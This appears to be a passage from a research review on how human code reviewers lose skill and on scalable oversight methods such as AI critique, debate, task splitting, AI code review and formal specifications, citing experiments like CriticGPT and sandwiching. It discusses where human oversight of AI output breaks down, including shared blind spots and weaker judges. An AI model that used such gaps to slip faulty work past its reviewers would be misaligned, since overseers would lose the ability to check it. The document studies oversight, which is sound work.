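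Unused skills fade at very different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites research in which emergency airway skills declined four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasted more than a year. Most of this research followed novices or recent graduates, so it offers little guidance on how long an experienced code reviewer could go without practice.

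### Translators who correct machine drafts

As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to correcting a machine's drafts, which the industry calls post-editing. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that freelance programmers now face the same change.

Clients pay translators less to correct a machine translation (post-editing) than to translate from scratch, although finding an error in a fluent draft can take more care than writing a new draft. Rajpal argues that freelancers learn mainly through paid work, so they lose income and practice when clients hire them only to correct AI output. As AI improves, it may take over the corrections too. Freelance coders often lack the colleagues who review an employed developer's code and the employer who may pay for training.

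This is a plausible argument about how work is changing, but it doesn't show that translators became worse at translating. Rajpal's position paper draws on published research and unfinished interviews with freelancers, and it doesn't test anyone's skill. Post-editors may keep more of their skill than code reviewers do, because a translator can compare every sentence of a draft with the original. The shop developer can compare the code only with her request to stop the page from crashing.

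### What carries over to code review

Like pilots, code reviewers have to stay alert for errors that seldom appear. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in roughly one patient in four, which regularly reminded them why they were looking, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing a false altimeter reading. As AI tools improve and faults in their code become rarer, reviewers will be in a position more like the pilot's. If developers are right that they write less code and use the debugger less, they are also losing practice.

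However, a doctor who misses an adenoma can't easily go back once the examination is over, and a pilot close to a stall has seconds to act. A developer can reread a change the next morning, run it with unusual inputs or ask a colleague to look at it. If the Polish doctors' problem was inattention, a software team could correct a similar lapse much more easily by having someone read the code again.

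Reading code a second time does little for a developer who has lost the skill to review it. If she no longer thinks to ask what a function should do with an empty list, a line that returns zero for one will look just as sensible the next day. Many developers also lack the time for a second reading, because they already have more AI-written code than they can read.

### Required practice

Aviation has rules about keeping in practice. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots who haven't flown for six months aren't allowed to fly by instruments, although they can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes repeated notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable.

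Accidents are one reason for this caution. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes how Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings and the automation handed control to the crew. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. Airline industry guidance now recommends regular manual flying.

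Software has no general equivalent. Most developers need no licence, and no regulator checks how recently they have found a bug without help. Wu and colleagues found that some developers choose to work without an agent to learn or practise. But METR struggled to get developers to work without AI, even for pay, which suggests that a voluntary scheme would miss many of those who need it most.

Casner and colleagues concluded that following the flight director's instructions probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument-scanning skills sharp. Correcting an agent's draft may also be poor practice for working out what a program should do. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when instruments failed, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. A team that wants to keep its reviewers' skills may therefore need to vary the faults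 they practise on.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with AI turned off, and measure doctors' performance both with and without it. A software team could similarly plant different errors in an unfamiliar program twice a year and ask its developers to find them without AI. This would take each developer a few hours. A first test before the team adopted agents would also supply the baseline that researchers lack. Nobody has shown that such sessions would preserve the skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

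## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI work

In a 2026 test, the best AI reviewer found 72% of the known bugs in changes to open-source programs. If AI can do that much of the checking, it matters less if a developer gets worse at finding faults. But someone still has to say what the program should do and decide whether the AI's criticisms are right. Few experiments have measured how much worse less skilled people are at these two tasks.

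### What each method asks of a person

Researchers developed scalable oversight methods mainly for training AI models, using a person's verdict on each answer as the training signal. A developer can use the same methods to decide whether to accept code.

The simplest method is AI critique. The online shop's developer gives a second AI system her request ("stop the product page from crashing") and the repaired ratings function, and it lists possible faults. She then decides which of these are real and worth fixing. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, assume that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. That seems right here, because if the critic reports that the function returns zero for unrated products, she only has to look up how the shop uses that number. If the critic misses the zero, she has to notice it herself.

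In a debate about the fix, one AI system might say that zero is a normal default, and the other might say that the shop sorts products by this number. The debate brings the sorting problem to the attention of the developer, who is the judge, but she still has to see that it settles the argument, and she may have to read the sorting code to check the claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that debate works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

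A third approach is to split the work into parts small enough for a person to check, often with help from AI trained on simpler tasks. Small mistakes then add up. A developer who misjudges one part in twenty, with each mistake independent of the others, has only a 36% chance of judging every part of a twenty-part change correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a related method in which a person checks one model's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, so they weaken as the person loses skill.

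Splitting can also hide a fault in how the parts interact. Returning zero does no harm inside the ratings function, and sorting a page by average rating is sensible, so someone still has to check the two together.

### The founding experiments

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and they found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 50% more often.

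Most of the flaws that people reported with help came straight from the model. They took about as many flaws from it as unassisted people found in total, so they must have added only about half as many of their own. Perhaps the model had already listed the flaws they would have found, or perhaps they stopped looking. There were also signs that models could recognise flaws without putting them into words, so a model that reports no flaw may still have detected one.

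*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get good answers from an unreliable assistant. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, whose answers show how well the participants did. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words. Participants could question the assistant, an Anthropic chat model, however they liked.

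| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Some participants used a rough form of splitting. They asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that the assistant couldn't just defend its earlier answers.

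The results for each task come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth from each task because these two scored higher unaided (84% and 89%) than the assistant. Excluding them fits the design, which needs participants who know less than the AI, but it means the experiment can't show how the assistant's help affects people who know more than it does. The remaining participants were also overconfident. When their combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to check them.

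Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the extra messages needn't have misled anyone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, without anyone judging the assistant's reasoning. If the gains came from what people already knew, they will shrink as the AI comes to know more, and they would shrink faster if people also knew less.

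In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from exam questions to code, training CriticGPT, a model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle errors in the code and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and training pushed CriticGPT towards the kind they rated highly.

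The human reviewers in the test had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted errors than the reviewers did. With CriticGPT's help, people wrote much more complete reviews than they did alone. These reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints. People mostly kept or deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticism.

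McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the human reviewers caught fewer errors: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the subject or the library, and some errors were very hard to spot. The researchers think the short reviews mattered most. In the simple model of catching errors, this suggests that inspection limited the reviewers at least as much as recognition did. The code was short and in a single file, unlike most of what coding agents now produce.

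### Debate with human judges

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people, on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments made no difference overall, although it helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

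Later results for full debates are better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

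Guessing would score 50%, so the judges did only somewhat better than chance after a debate. Groups whose votes were weighted by members' confidence reached 65.3%. A team could hardly rely on such judges alone to approve code, but a developer can also check code by running it, which isn't possible with a claim about aviation history.

All these judges were non-experts, so the experiments can't show how much an expert would gain. Judges' existing beliefs do seem to matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with a debate than with a single adviser. This was true of both sceptics and people with mainstream views, but the benefits were clearest for the mainstream group. The result fits the idea that judges need some correct knowledge to use a debate well, although holding mainstream views isn't the same as being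 skilled at weighing arguments.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Judging may also get harder as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared oversight methods in four games, one of them about backdoors hidden in code. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

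### AI reviews of code

The most direct test of AI-assisted code review with professionals is a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted problems such as logic errors, misleading comments and duplicated code in small programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. The developers had no AI review for some programs, a ChatGPT review for others, and for the rest a review that correctly listed every planted problem and that the researchers falsely presented as AI-generated.

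| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already in the review they received (average) | None | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review seems to have replaced the developers' own search for problems. They kept 89% of its points on average, added few of the planted problems it had missed, and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Across all their reviews, developers without AI commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The differences in review time could be due to chance, but there was no sign that even a perfect review saved time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have done their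 own review.

Developers who had the complete review kept nearly every point in it. Since all the points were correct, nobody can tell whether the developers judged each one or took them on trust. Including a few false points in the review would have made this clearer.

Years of experience made no measurable difference to how many planted problems people found, although more experienced developers were more confident. This is weak evidence against the idea that a reviewer's skill matters, because years of experience are a poor measure of skill and Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any seasoned developer could easily understand. A separate test of the reviewers' ability to find faults would have answered the question better, but they weren't given one.

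AI reviewers have since become much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. They checked whether an AI reviewer pointed out that bug in its first five comments. The reviewer caught 47.7% of the bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, about five months later. Each review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

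Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change became part of the program. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI together would catch 82.1%. They added the bugs the AI caught to those people had caught without it, so nobody reviewed code with the AI's help. If people search less once they have a list of faults, as Tufano's developers did, the real total would be lower. The human figure also doesn't measure the share of all bugs that people catch, because the collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

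The test counted missed bugs but not false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a developer would still have to decide which were right.

The AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Spotting the shop's faulty line also takes wider knowledge, because returning zero looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the shop sorts its products. Yang and colleagues advise teams to give AI reviewers more information about the project, but a team with a lot of cognitive debt may no longer know enough to provide it.

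### Explanations and diagrams

AI can also help people understand code well enough to judge it themselves. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs, half of them with Google's Gemini available to explain the code, and then answer questions without it. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention.

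With Gemini, reaction times were 11.2% slower. They were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. Students scored 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without it, and rated the effort about the same. (Despite the paper's title, they didn't report that the work felt easier.)

White and colleagues think the students were doing two jobs at once, reading the code and managing the AI. They acknowledge that slower reactions can also mean deeper engagement. The questions were too easy to settle this, since students got full marks on more than half the programs. The longest program was only about 70 lines, so explanations could add little. About a quarter of the students let the AI's explanations largely replace reading the code, and one of them said they had "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

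Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tried a diagram instead. Their tool shows a project as a few boxes, one for each thing the software does, with labelled arrows between them. An AI model draws the diagram and updates it after each change, and the tool highlights the parts the coding agent changed. In the shop, an arrow from "ratings" to "product order" could alert the developer that the ratings fix might affect the order of products.

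Sixteen developers used an agent to make three changes to a text-formatting program, half with a diagram and half with only a chat. On questions about the features they had just built, the median scores were 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. Each group earned 44 points in total. The diagram group earned 37 of its points for knowing how parts of the program related, compared with 27 for the chat-only group. The chat-only group scored higher for knowing where particular code was.

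Knowing how parts relate is probably more useful to a reviewer than knowing where they are, because anyone can search for a location. But the participants could look at the tool while answering, so those with the diagram may have read some answers from it. A developer at work could do the same, provided the diagram was right. If the AI left out the arrow from ratings to product order, the developer would have no reason to suspect a connection. All eight participants who used the diagram still admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

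### Whether a second AI is an independent check

Some people conclude from results like Yang's that AI reviewers can replace a human's line-by-line understanding of the code. Critics reply that a reviewer who can't judge the AI's critique is again accepting an answer on trust. If the shop developer asks an AI whether the fix is correct and repeats its verdict as her own, she is seeking executive help with the review, just as she did with the code.

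This happens to experts too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. A criticism of a paper's code seemed correct to one scientist, who couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all the code. Another, assessing a criticism written by a Claude model, wrote, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code."

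Trusting an AI reviewer can be reasonable. A developer who follows one that catches 72% of known bugs may well approve fewer faults than an expert who approves changes unread. But trust is risky when the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, in which every model they tested approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both explained what it was supposed to do. In another case, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and looked for problems elsewhere in the file.

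Using several different models may not help much. The same study combined three separate reviews of each change. Averaged over the two kinds of bug, three reviews by the same OpenAI model caught 60.8%, while three by different models caught 59.8%. A single review by the OpenAI model caught 57.3%. This is consistent with the models sharing blind spots, although the AI that merged the reviews may have dropped some good findings, and two of the three models came from OpenAI.

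People and AI reviewers seem to miss different problems. In Yang's data, human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. A person is therefore a useful second reviewer, but only if she looks at the code before reading the AI's comments, or at least looks for problems they don't mention.

Knowing whether to trust AI reviewers also depends on human skill. Yang and colleagues could measure the reviewers only because people had confirmed and fixed the bugs. The researchers recommend that teams build similar tests from their own past bugs and repeat them as models change. A team whose developers could no longer tell a real bug from a false alarm would struggle to do this, and would have to rely on tests that others had run on different code.

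For now, Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports review without people only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Somebody still has to decide which changes qualify. The shop's fix would probably seem to qualify, because it is one line long and stops a crash.

### Tests and proofs

Tests can show that a program works even if nobody understands it. In the Vibe-GUIDE experiment, every participant passed every test on all three tasks, although the typical participant earned only about a third of the marks for knowing how the new features worked. That might satisfy an employer who wanted only those features, but the participants didn't have to decide what counted as correct, because the researchers had written the tests (64 of them for the last task).

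A formal proof that code meets its specification goes further, because it can cover every input and not only the ones someone chose to test. Suppose the specification for the ratings function says:

*For every list of ratings, the function returns a number from 0 to 5.*

The faulty function meets this specification, since zero is a number from 0 to 5. The proof checker would be right to accept it, and new products would still go to the bottom of the page. A better specification would say:

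*For a list with at least one rating, the function returns the total divided by the number of ratings. For an empty list, it returns no value.*

The faulty function can't meet the second specification, so no valid proof exists and the checker would reject any attempted proof. The checker is equally reliable in both cases, but the shop gets a correct page only if someone chooses the second specification.

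If the developer asked an AI tool to stop the crash and it wrote the first specification, she would have to notice that it permits zero for an unrated product. That is much easier than finding the same fault in three hundred lines of code, and she wouldn't need to know Python. She could also spot-check the specification by asking what it allows for an empty list or a single rating. For a whole shop, though, the specification could run to many pages, and she would have to check that its parts fit together.

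With proof, developers could therefore lose much of their skill at tracing code without harming oversight. They would still need to think of the unusual cases and decide what should happen in each. Many developers learned to do that by writing programs that failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. None of these experiments tested whether people can learn or keep this habit by reading specifications.
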